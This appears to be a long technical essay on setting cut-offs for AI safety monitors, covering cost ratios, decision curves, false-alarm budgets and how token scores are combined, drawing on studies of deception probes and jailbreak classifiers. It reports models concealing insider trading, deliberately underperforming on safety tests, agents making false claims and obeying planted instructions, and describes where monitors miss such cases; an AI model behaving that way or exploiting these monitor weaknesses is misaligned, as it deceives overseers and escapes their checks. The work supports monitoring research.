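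Elkan's formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate assumes that only the proportion of harmful cases has changed, and that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before.

Other kinds of miscalibration have no formula. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases in the right order but usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He advises searching the data for the raw score that corresponds to the desired probability. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best cut-off this way amounts to recalibrating the model and then applying the formula. For the types of classifier he examined, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. He advises against building the costs into training by changing the share of harmful examples, because this had little effect on those classifiers.

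### What to count as a cost

Correct decisions usually have costs too. A reviewer, for example, spends at least as long on a true alarm as on a false one. Elkan's version of the rule accounts for this by giving each of the four outcomes its own cost. $C_{FA}$ becomes the extra cost of raising an alarm on a harmless case instead of letting it pass, and $C_M$ becomes the extra cost of letting a harmful case pass instead of raising an alarm.

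The second definition matters for monitors because an alarm doesn't always prevent the harm. If half of the blocked users get the same help from another model, the cost of a miss is only about half the harm of the attack. In the running example, halving $R$ raises the cut-off by 0.28. The better the response to an alarm works, the lower the cut-off should be. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) makes the same point about a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it, but if it lowers the risk by a fifth, the limit falls to 5%.

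Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The best cut-off is therefore a 15% chance of fraud for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment. By the same reasoning, an operator whose monitor covers both spam and help with biological weapons should use a different probability cut-off for each.

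Nobody knows these costs precisely for AI misuse, but when harm is rare, an operator needs to know how much worse one error is than the other, at least to the nearest order of magnitude. A miss is worse than a false alarm in four of the five rows of the table above, yet the cut-offs in those rows range from 1.25 to 4.01. Smits says that a rough judgement about which error is worse is enough for a decision-theoretic approach, which is too optimistic for rare harms.

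### The weights behind a probe at Google DeepMind

Many developers weight the error rates instead of stating costs. For their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-off that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives". Hard negatives are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

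At first sight, a weight of 50 against 5 suggests that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Minimizing $10\cdot\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}$, where FNR is the share of harmful cases missed, means raising an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Setting this equal to the right-hand side of the cost rule gives

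$$\frac{C_M}{C_{FA}} = \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

A 10 to 1 weighting therefore treats the two errors as equally costly only if one request in 11 is an attack. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the weighting treats a miss as being as costly as about 100 false alarms, and if one in 10,000 is, as about 1,000 false alarms. The last case is the same trade-off that gave a cut-off of 2.17 in the running example. Kramár and colleagues don't publish a base rate or a cost per error, so outsiders can't tell which trade-off they intended. They say they chose the weights because one class of traffic is rare and because they want to flag ordinary prompts almost never, though they accept an occasional false alarm on a hard negative.

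The weight of 2 has a similar interpretation. If a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, weights of 50 and 2 suit traffic with 25 ordinary requests for every harmless security question. If such questions are rarer than that, the weights imply that a false alarm is worse for a security professional than for anyone else.

This third weight did not affect the cut-off, though, because Kramár and colleagues set the cut-off on validation data that contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. Hard negatives were in the training and test data, so their weight affected only the final test score. On the test data, the probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives, and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Multiplied by their weights, these rates contribute 35, 13 and 43 to the total. The hard negatives' share is small but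 not negligible, so including them in the validation data might have raised the cut-off a little.

Kramár and colleagues also used different kinds of ordinary prompts in the two sets, with only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing, so that they wouldn't judge the cut-off on the kind of traffic they had tuned it on. This makes for a harder and more rigorous test, but it also means they chose the cut-off using traffic that looks less like cyberattacks than coding requests do.

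The weight of 5 was originally 1. Kramár and colleagues raised it after seeing that the probes produced few false alarms but missed a very large share of attacks. With the old weights, the same type of probe flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks, about twice the share it missed with the new weights. They report both sets of results, but they chose the weights partly by looking at the error rates and deciding which looked acceptable. They also tried fixed limits on false alarms, but found them confusing because small changes in a probe could make its score jump.

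The change of weights even affected which monitor did best. With a weight of 5 on misses, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, had a weighted test error of 2.04%, against 2.64% for the selected type of probe. Under the old weights, which put a weight of only 1 on misses, and with a cut-off chosen to suit them, the probe had 0.88% and Gemini 1.32%. The prompted model gives a verdict and has no cut-off to adjust, so its unweighted error rates were the same under both sets of weights.

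### Comparing cut-offs when people disagree about costs

Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to handle disagreements about the cost ratio in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They calculate how useful a test is at each ratio a reasonable person might choose, and plot the results as a curve.

Their starting point is the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would want treatment, the threshold probability $p_t$. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The measure of usefulness is the net benefit,

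$$\text{NB} = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} - (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The first term counts the cases found. The second subtracts the false alarms, each weighted as one-ninth of a case found, because the doctor would accept up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer.

In their example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a simple test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. For the doctor with the 10% threshold, the test has a net benefit of $0.04 - 0.09/9 = 0.03$, which is worth as much as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero at this threshold, the same as biopsying none. A doctor who is more worried about cancer, with a threshold below about 7%, would do better to skip the test and biopsy everyone.

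If one miss is as bad as $k$ false alarms, then $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is $1/k$. The table gives the net benefit of four cut-offs in the running example. Each value is the number of harmful cases per million that a monitor with no false alarms would have to catch to do equally well. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off 1.25 | Cut-off 1.64 | Cut-off 2.33 | Cut-off 3.09 |
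|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −967 | −420 | −43 | 18 |
| 300 | −263 | −86 | 24 | 24 |
| 1,000 | −16 | 30 | 47 | 27 |
| 3,000 | 54 | 64 | 54 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 75 | 56 | 28 |

Of these four cut-offs, 2.33 is the best for anyone who considers one miss as bad as about 310 to 1,700 false alarms. Two managers who put this ratio at 400 and 1,500 can therefore agree on the cut-off. The exact ratio matters little within this range. At a ratio of 1,000, the optimal cut-off is 2.17, with a net benefit of 48, compared with 47 at 2.33. Being wrong by a factor of ten is far more serious, and overestimating the ratio is worse than underestimating it. If the true ratio is 100, the false alarms at a cut-off of 1.25 outweigh the benefit many times over, whereas if it is 10,000, a cut-off of 3.09 still achieves about a third of the possible benefit.

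All these figures assume a base rate of one in 10,000. If harm were half as common, the range in which a cut-off of 2.33 is best would shift to between about 620 and 3,400. The base rate has to come from real traffic, not from a test set. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty with case-control studies, which recruit fixed numbers of ill and healthy people. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts decision curve analysis to these studies.

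In a standard decision curve for a model that outputs probabilities, the cut-off moves with the threshold probability, so the doctor with the 10% threshold treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that the link between threshold and costs relies on calibrated scores. A decision curve can therefore reveal miscalibration that the AUROC doesn't detect. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing a model's predictions by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk is 4% and might decline a biopsy.

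The Brier score summarizes a model's performance in a single number, which is more convenient than a curve. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm). Flores and colleagues explain that this equals the average cost of the model's errors when every relative cost from 0 to 1 counts equally. When harms are rare, nearly all of that average covers relative costs that no operator has. For example, cost ratios between 300 and 3,000 make up only 0.3% of it. Flores and colleagues therefore derive versions of the Brier score that average over a limited range of costs, which an operator could set to the range under dispute.

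### Cut-offs that look better than they are

All these calculations treat the TPR and FPR at each cut-off as known. In practice, developers estimate them from labelled examples, so the estimates depend partly on chance. Some cut-offs look better than they are because a few harmful examples happened to score just above them. A developer who picks the cut-off that looks best will tend to pick one of these, and the monitor will then do worse on new cases than estimated. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues studied this problem for medical tests in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* and warned that it can make the published accuracy too optimistic.

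*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect by drawing many small samples from a large database of people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. In the full database, the best cut-off was a score of 8 or higher. The researchers picked the cut-off that looked best in each sample and compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of the cut-off of 8 in the full database.

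| People in the sample | Average overestimate of the TPR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

The estimated share of healthy people who tested negative was off by less than one percentage point on average at every sample size. A likely reason is that most people in such a sample aren't depressed, so the researchers had far fewer cases to estimate the TPR from. Developers of monitors, similarly, usually have plenty of harmless traffic and few real attacks.

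The extreme case is a cut-off low enough to catch every harmful example in the data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two cut-offs for each of its classifiers, and one of them is of this kind. The TPR on those data is 100% by construction, but if there are $n$ harmful examples and new harmful cases come from the same source, the cut-off will catch $n/(n+1)$ of the new cases on average. With 20 examples this is 95%, and there is a 12% chance that the true TPR is below 90%.

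The standard remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of examples and measure the error rates on another, as Kramár and colleagues did. They had a second reason to use separate data, because they had also used the validation data to pick the best of 100 randomly initialised probes of each type. When examples are too scarce to set some aside, a developer can use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and holds out each one in turn. In simulations, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, found that repeated cross-validation with ten parts was the best way to correct decision curves for this kind of optimism. Both methods give a fairer estimate of how good a cut-off is, but neither improves one that was chosen from too few examples.

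Searching for the best cut-off can also make a useless score look predictive. Cancer researchers commonly tried every observed value of a tumour marker as a cut-off, tested whether patients above and below it survived equally long, and reported the cut-off with the smallest P value. (A P value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the marker had nothing to do with survival.) Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warns that this method gives a useless marker a P value below 0.05 about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A researcher using it would need a P value of about 0.002 to have the evidence that 0.05 normally provides. In one breast cancer study, correcting for the search raised the P values of two markers from 0.022 to 0.29 and from 0.003 to 0.06.

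A developer would make the same mistake by trying dozens of cut-offs, checking whether the accounts each one flags later turn out to be malicious, and then reporting the best result. Testing the continuous score once avoids the problem.

Cut-offs found in this way also vary from study to study. Altman mentions a review of 11 studies of another breast cancer marker. The cut-offs ranged from 24 to 78 units and the estimated effects differed greatly, probably in part because some researchers had searched for the smallest P value. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* now recommends in its checklist that researchers describe how they chose their cut-offs.

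## Setting a cut-off from a false-alarm budget

Developers of AI monitors commonly set a cut-off by choosing the highest FPR they are willing to accept, which is the false-alarm budget, and then scoring a set of harmless examples. The cut-off is the score that only that share of the examples exceed. With 10,000 harmless examples and a budget of 1%, the cut-off is the 101st highest score, because 100 examples score above it. Developers can do this without estimating how bad each kind of error is.

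This method needs no base rate and no harmful examples, which are usually scarce. It also suits operators limited mainly by staff. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms, at five minutes per alarm, can handle 720 a day. If the monitor scores a million cases a day, the false-alarm budget is about 0.07%. In the running example, this puts the cut-off at 3.19, where the monitor catches about a quarter of harmful cases. The 1% budget that researchers often use is a convention.

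### What a budget implies about costs

The idea comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proposed in 1933 limiting one kind of error while minimizing the other. For a monitor, this means choosing the rule with the highest TPR among all rules whose FPR is at most $\alpha$. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the general solution, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The best rule raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, chosen so that the FPR equals $\alpha$. In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so no rule with an FPR of at most 1% has a higher TPR than a cut-off of 2.33.

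The cost rule also compares the likelihood ratio with a constant, so every budget implies a cost ratio. At a cut-off of 2.33, the likelihood ratio is about 15. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, an operator with a 1% budget treats one miss as about as bad as 680 false alarms. If harmful cases become ten times as common and the budget stays at 1%, the implied ratio falls to 68. The cost rule would lower the cut-off in response, but the budget rule leaves it unchanged.

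*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) uses two normal curves to compare a cut-off set from a false-alarm budget with one that minimizes total errors. A 5% budget gives a cut-off of 1.65, however common positive cases are. When positive cases are twice as common as negative ones, the cut-off that minimizes total errors is 0.65, which gives a false-positive rate of 25.7%. A fixed budget keeps the reviewers' workload predictable, but an operator should reconsider it after learning that attacks have become more common.

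### How many harmless examples a budget needs

The score that 1% of the examples exceed only estimates the score that 1% of all harmless cases would exceed. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless. For each data set, they chose the lowest cut-off that kept the FPR in the data at or below 5%. Only about half of these cut-offs had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation didn't help, because it also uses the full budget and leaves no safety margin.

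A developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the budget can get a margin by choosing a higher score from the list. Let $q$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases exceed. A cut-off below $q$ breaks the budget. Suppose the developer has $n$ independent harmless examples and uses the highest of their scores as the cut-off. This cut-off is below $q$ only if all $n$ examples score below $q$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of breaking the budget is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping this chance at or below 5% requires

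$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| False-alarm budget | Fewest harmless examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum number of harmless examples is roughly three divided by the budget. In the running example, the cut-off has to be about 4.67 for half of the alarms to be right. At that cut-off, the FPR is about 0.00015% and the monitor catches fewer than 2 in 100 harmful cases. Guaranteeing such a low FPR would take about two million harmless examples.

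With more examples than the minimum, the developer can use a lower score. The $r$-th highest score is below $q$ only if fewer than $r$ of the examples score above $q$. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of breaking the budget is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The developer picks the largest $r$ for which this sum is at most 5%. Tong and colleagues prove that the bound holds for any monitor that outputs a score, whatever the distribution of its scores. The table shows this calculation for a 1% budget in the running example.

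| Harmless examples | Cut-off | Average true FPR | Harmful cases caught at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 54% |
| unlimited | exact 1% point | 1% | 57% |

With a small set of examples, the monitor therefore catches fewer harmful cases. With 299 examples, the developer can guarantee that false alarms stay within budget, but on average the monitor uses only a third of that budget and misses 15 more harmful cases in every 100 than it would with unlimited data.

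The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The examples must be independent, so 299 messages from one long conversation don't count as 299 examples. They must come from the same distribution as the harmless cases the monitor will score in use. They also must not have been used to train the monitor. A probe tends to score the harmless examples it trained on lower than new ones, so a cut-off based on its training examples would be too low. Tong and colleagues therefore train on half of the harmless data and set the cut-off on the other half.

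### Tied scores and small samples

Suppose a language model prompted to act as a monitor gives 0.5% of harmless examples a score of 95, 3% a score of 90, and the rest lower scores. Alerting only on scores above 90 gives an FPR of 0.5%, and including scores of 90 raises it to 3.5%, so no cut-off gives exactly 1%. Gao shows that the bound still holds with ties if the alarm goes off only for scores strictly above the cut-off. The developer then stays within the budget but can't use all of it.

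The test in the Neyman-Pearson lemma uses the rest of the false-alarm budget by raising an alarm for a random share of the cases that score exactly at the cut-off. In this example, the monitor would raise an alarm for every case above 90 and a random sixth of those at exactly 90, which brings the FPR to 1%. Random selection is reasonable for deciding which cases a reviewer reads, but a company would struggle to justify it to a user whose account it had blocked.

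Coarse scores make ties unavoidable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro read other models' transcripts and rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. They counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose by judgement rather than from data. With only eleven possible ratings, a developer with a 1% false-alarm budget might find no cut-off that gives a rate close to 1%. If more than 1% of harmless transcripts got a 10, even a monitor that flagged only 10s would exceed the budget, and the developer could stay within it only by never raising an alarm.

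If a developer has fewer than 59 harmless examples, even a cut-off at the highest of their scores has more than a 5% chance of exceeding a 5% false-alarm budget. The developer could set the cut-off higher, but the examples don't show how much higher is enough. The developer could estimate this by assuming that scores follow a normal curve, but the estimate would depend on the far tail of the curve, where there is no data to check the assumption. Gao's rule is to set no cut-off in this case. The monitor then raises no alarms, and Gao doesn't count its FPR of zero as a success.

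According to Tong and colleagues, the alternative is to accept a larger false-alarm budget or less confidence. With 23 examples, a developer could be 95% sure of an FPR below 12.2%, or 91% sure of one below 10%. An operator can also do without a cut-off and have reviewers read the highest-scoring cases each day until they run out of time. This relies only on the ranking, but a monitor that blocks automatically still needs a cut-off.

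### AUROC and strict budgets

The gap between a high AUROC and a low TPR can be much wider than in the running example. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on transcripts of AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox. In 37 of the runs, the agent made a false claim that the record of its actions contradicted. The probe's AUROC was 0.979.

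| Budget | Runs with false claims that the probe caught, of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 2% | 21 |
| 5% | 37 |

The budget applied to single turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm probably exceeded it. The detection rates are also imprecise, because catching 7 of only 37 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 35%. But every row uses the same 37 runs, and raising the budget from 1% to 2% tripled the number caught, which no one could have predicted from the AUROC alone.

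The monitor with the higher AUROC can catch fewer harmful cases at a given false-alarm budget. A second invented monitor gives 70% of harmful cases scores around a mean of 5 and can't distinguish the other 30% from harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.85, against 0.96 for the running example, but at an FPR of 1% it catches 70% of harmful cases, against 57% for the running example. The 30% it misses lower its AUROC a great deal, but most of them would have been hard to catch within a strict budget anyway.

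*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that researchers report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic scales so that low FPRs are visible. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how language models represent lies, instead uses AUROC as its primary measure because it aims to learn how well activations separate truth from lies in general. It acknowledges that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on the FPR, but leaves those to future work. AUROC is a reasonable measure for studying representations, but an operator can't choose a monitor based on it.

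### An audit of four monitors

Gao carried out the most thorough test of budget cut-offs for AI monitors among the studies discussed here. It covers four settings:

- **High-stakes conversations:** the monitor detects the high-stakes conversations in the data set of McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusals:** the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
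- **AgentDojo:** the monitor predicts whether an AI agent will obey instructions that an attacker has planted in its data.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** the monitor predicts whether an agent that uses customer-management software through a browser will fail at its task.

In each setting, Gao compared a probe with a monitor that used only visible information, such as the text, and with a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao set cut-offs for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence and fixed them before applying them to the test data. The table shows the joint monitor's results.

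| Setting | Harmless cases for setting the cut-off | AUROC | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no cut-off | no cut-off |

Gao decided in advance to require a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. Gao distinguishes three reasons: too little data to set a cut-off, poor separation between harmful and harmless cases at the top of the scale, and a cut-off that doesn't carry over to new cases.

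ST-WebAgentBench is the clearest example of too little data. With only 23 independent harmless cases, Gao could not guarantee staying within either false-alarm budget, even though the monitor ranked cases fairly well.

Lack of data also partly explains why the monitor for high-stakes conversations had a TPR of only 64.2% despite an AUROC of 0.957. Its cut-off was the highest of only 69 scores, and its FPR on the test data was about a seventh of the 5% budget. At that FPR, the running example, which has almost the same AUROC, would catch about 51% of harmful cases. On the same test data, the cut-off for a 10% budget produced an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 74.2%, so using the full 5% would have caught at least that share of harmful cases. More harmless examples might have brought the TPR close to 80%.

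For refusals, the main problem at the 5% budget was poor separation. Gao had 372 harmless cases, and even at the plain 5% cut-off, without the safety margin, the probe caught only 74.8%. The plain 10% cut-off caught 81.3%, but its false-positive rate was 11.4%, which was over the budget. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the original training data. On the remaining 762 requests, the joint monitor caught 70.6% at the 5% budget and 77.4% at 10%, so the overlap doesn't change the conclusion.

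On AgentDojo, cut-offs set for a 10% false-alarm budget gave an FPR of 18.7% for the probe and 20.0% for the other two monitors. The probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases. If those cases came from the same distribution as the 100 used to set its cut-off, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would be under 0.2%. Gao used different user tasks for the two sets, as any developer would have to, and that may have been enough to shift the scores.

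The FPR also varied by type of task. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor had an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that involved the messaging service Slack. The guarantee covers the average over all harmless cases, so an operator who wants to limit false alarms for each group of users needs enough harmless examples from each group.

More harmless examples would therefore help most with ST-WebAgentBench and high-stakes conversations. They would do little for refusals, where the monitor still fell short when Gao later used a larger share of the data to set the cut-off. For AgentDojo, the developer would need harmless examples that better resemble the cases the monitor scores in use. Adding more of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong FPR.

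In the audit, adding the probe to the text-based monitor still improved detection of high-stakes conversations. The AUROC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957, but the TPR at the 5% false-alarm budget rose from 38% to 64%.

Gao also found that AUROC and detection at a false-alarm budget can move in opposite directions in a real monitor. Retraining the refusal monitor to do well at FPRs from 0 to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% budget, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result doesn't establish this kind of training as a better method, because Gao had seen the test results before retraining, and a version aimed at the 5% budget lowered TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

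### What a budget measured on ordinary chat guarantees

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the cut-off of their deception probe at an FPR of 1% on chat unrelated to deception. They tested the probe on scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

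A cut-off that meets a false-alarm budget on unrelated chat may not meet it on honest answers in situations where deception is a theme, such as an honest report about a trade that might look suspicious. The probe's scores were much lower on unrelated chat than on the test scenarios, so it may partly detect text about deception and not only deceptive text.

In the running example, suppose 5% of harmless cases resemble harmful ones and have scores with a mean of 1.5 instead of 0. At a cut-off of 2.33, the monitor raises false alarms on 20% of these lookalike cases and 1% of the other harmless cases. The overall FPR is about 2%, twice the budget, and about half of the false alarms come from the lookalike cases.

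Cooney and colleagues found another problem when they tried to reproduce the result. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes one at a time. But the published code set the cut-off at the score that 1% of single tokens exceeded, rather than 1% of responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the TPR on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

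The corrected cut-off must have been higher, because fewer deceptive responses exceeded it. So the original cut-off would have flagged more than 1% of the harmless responses in their replication. This is a little surprising, since averaging over tokens usually smooths out extreme scores. Very short responses may be the reason, because each contributes few tokens to the pool but counts as a full response. Cooney and colleagues also note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned about unstable cut-offs, with small changes such as reading a different layer of the model causing large changes in the TPR.

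They then tested the same type of probe on 13 models they had trained to lie, for instance about deliberately doing badly at mathematics. They again set the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary chat would raise an alarm. The probe's AUROC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm) was only 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe therefore flagged lies only about four percentage points more often than honest answers.

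Poor ranking explains only part of this. If the scores followed two normal curves with equal spread, a well-placed cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at an AUROC of 0.75. Another probe, trained on the models' answers to the question "did you lie?", had the same AUROC and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 with a cut-off set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. The first probe's cut-off was evidently wrong for these models, even though it was right for ordinary chat.

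### Separate limits for different kinds of harmless text

One remedy is to set a separate false-alarm limit for each kind of harmless text that matters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic for two classifiers that protect a Claude model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). One classifier scores the user's input, and the other scores the model's output as the model writes it. The team trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, in this case about chemical weapons.

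An early version showed what happens without a strict budget. Its designers gave priority to blocking attacks, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of an input cut-off and an output cut-off. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

| Harmless data | Limit |
|---|---|
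| WildChat, conversations with several turns | FPR at most 0.5 percentage points above the unprotected model's |
| WildChat, single questions | FPR at most 5% |
| OR-Bench | FPR at most 5 percentage points above the unprotected model's |

WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench is a test for excessive refusals. Two of the limits count only the increase in refusals because the unprotected model already refuses some harmless requests.

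This is the Neyman-Pearson approach with several constraints. A combination of cut-offs has to satisfy all three limits, so the strictest one in practice determines how many jailbreaks the system can catch. The limits apply to the full system, which matters because a refusal is the same to a user whichever classifier caused it. If each classifier had its own 0.5% budget, the two together could refuse up to 1% of harmless conversations.

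Sharma and colleagues then checked the result on data they had not used to set the cut-offs. The protected model refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected one. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could easily be 0.2 or 0.6 percentage points.

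This is better evidence about real users than a budget based on a single set of unrelated chats, but it is still an average. Sharma and colleagues report that false alarms rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions, so students and chemists are more likely to be wrongly refused than the 0.38-point average would indicate.

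## What counts as one alarm: tokens, messages, conversations or tasks

The alarm unit is what the operator counts alarms by, such as the message, the conversation or the whole task. A false-alarm budget of 1% can therefore mean 1% of messages, conversations or tasks. The difference is large because most monitors score a conversation in many pieces. A probe scores every token, and a prompted language model may score each message or each step of an agent's work. The monitor then combines these scores into one and applies the cut-off to the combined score.

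The right unit depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm interrupts an agent, the agent's user cares about the chance of an interruption per task. If a reviewer reads the whole conversation after the first alarm, further alarms in that conversation add little work.

The base rate also depends on the unit. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and every conversation has ten messages. If every message in a harmful conversation is harmful, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If each harmful conversation contains only one harmful message, one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

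### Four ways to combine scores

In the table, $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens.

| Rule | Combined score | Weight of a single token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ | $1/T$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 1 for the highest token, 0 for the rest |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | $\max_t e_t$, where $e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$ and $e_0 = 0$ | at most $\alpha$ |
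| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$ | $1/w$ inside the highest window, 0 outside |

The EMA rule for probes comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study of prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight. Their probe that took the mean over tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A probe trained in the same way but using an EMA performed between two classifiers that need about 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the largest one. Their explanation is that the dangerous part of a long prompt may be tiny, so noise from the other tokens hides it in the mean.

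McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means to activation probes, using windows of 40 tokens, but found the opposite ranking. Their best probes used the mean or a weighted average of all tokens, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The maximum rules did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify high stakes.

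For detecting made-up answers, taking the maximum across tokens works better than averaging. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two on three language models and four sets of questions, and the maximum did better in all twelve combinations. The average gain for each model was between 1.5 and 2.1 points of AUROC. The paper took the maximum of learned token features before computing a score, rather than the maximum of token scores, but in both cases averaging can weaken a clue that only a few tokens carry.

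### How false alarms accumulate

Under the maximum rule, one high score anywhere is enough for an alarm. If a harmless conversation has $n$ pieces, and each independently has a chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each piece has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, ten pieces have about a 40% chance of raising at least one, assuming the false alarms are independent. Gao's audit therefore needed a stricter cut-off for sets of ten attempts than for single attempts.

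To keep the rate for the whole conversation at $\alpha$, the operator has to lower the rate per piece to $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$. The table shows the effect in the running example if each window (a stretch of text with one score) counts as a case.

| Windows per conversation | Harmless conversations flagged at a cut-off of 2.33 | Cut-off for a 1% FPR per conversation | Chance of catching a single harmful window |
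|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 57% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.09 | 28% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.72 | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4.26 | 4% |

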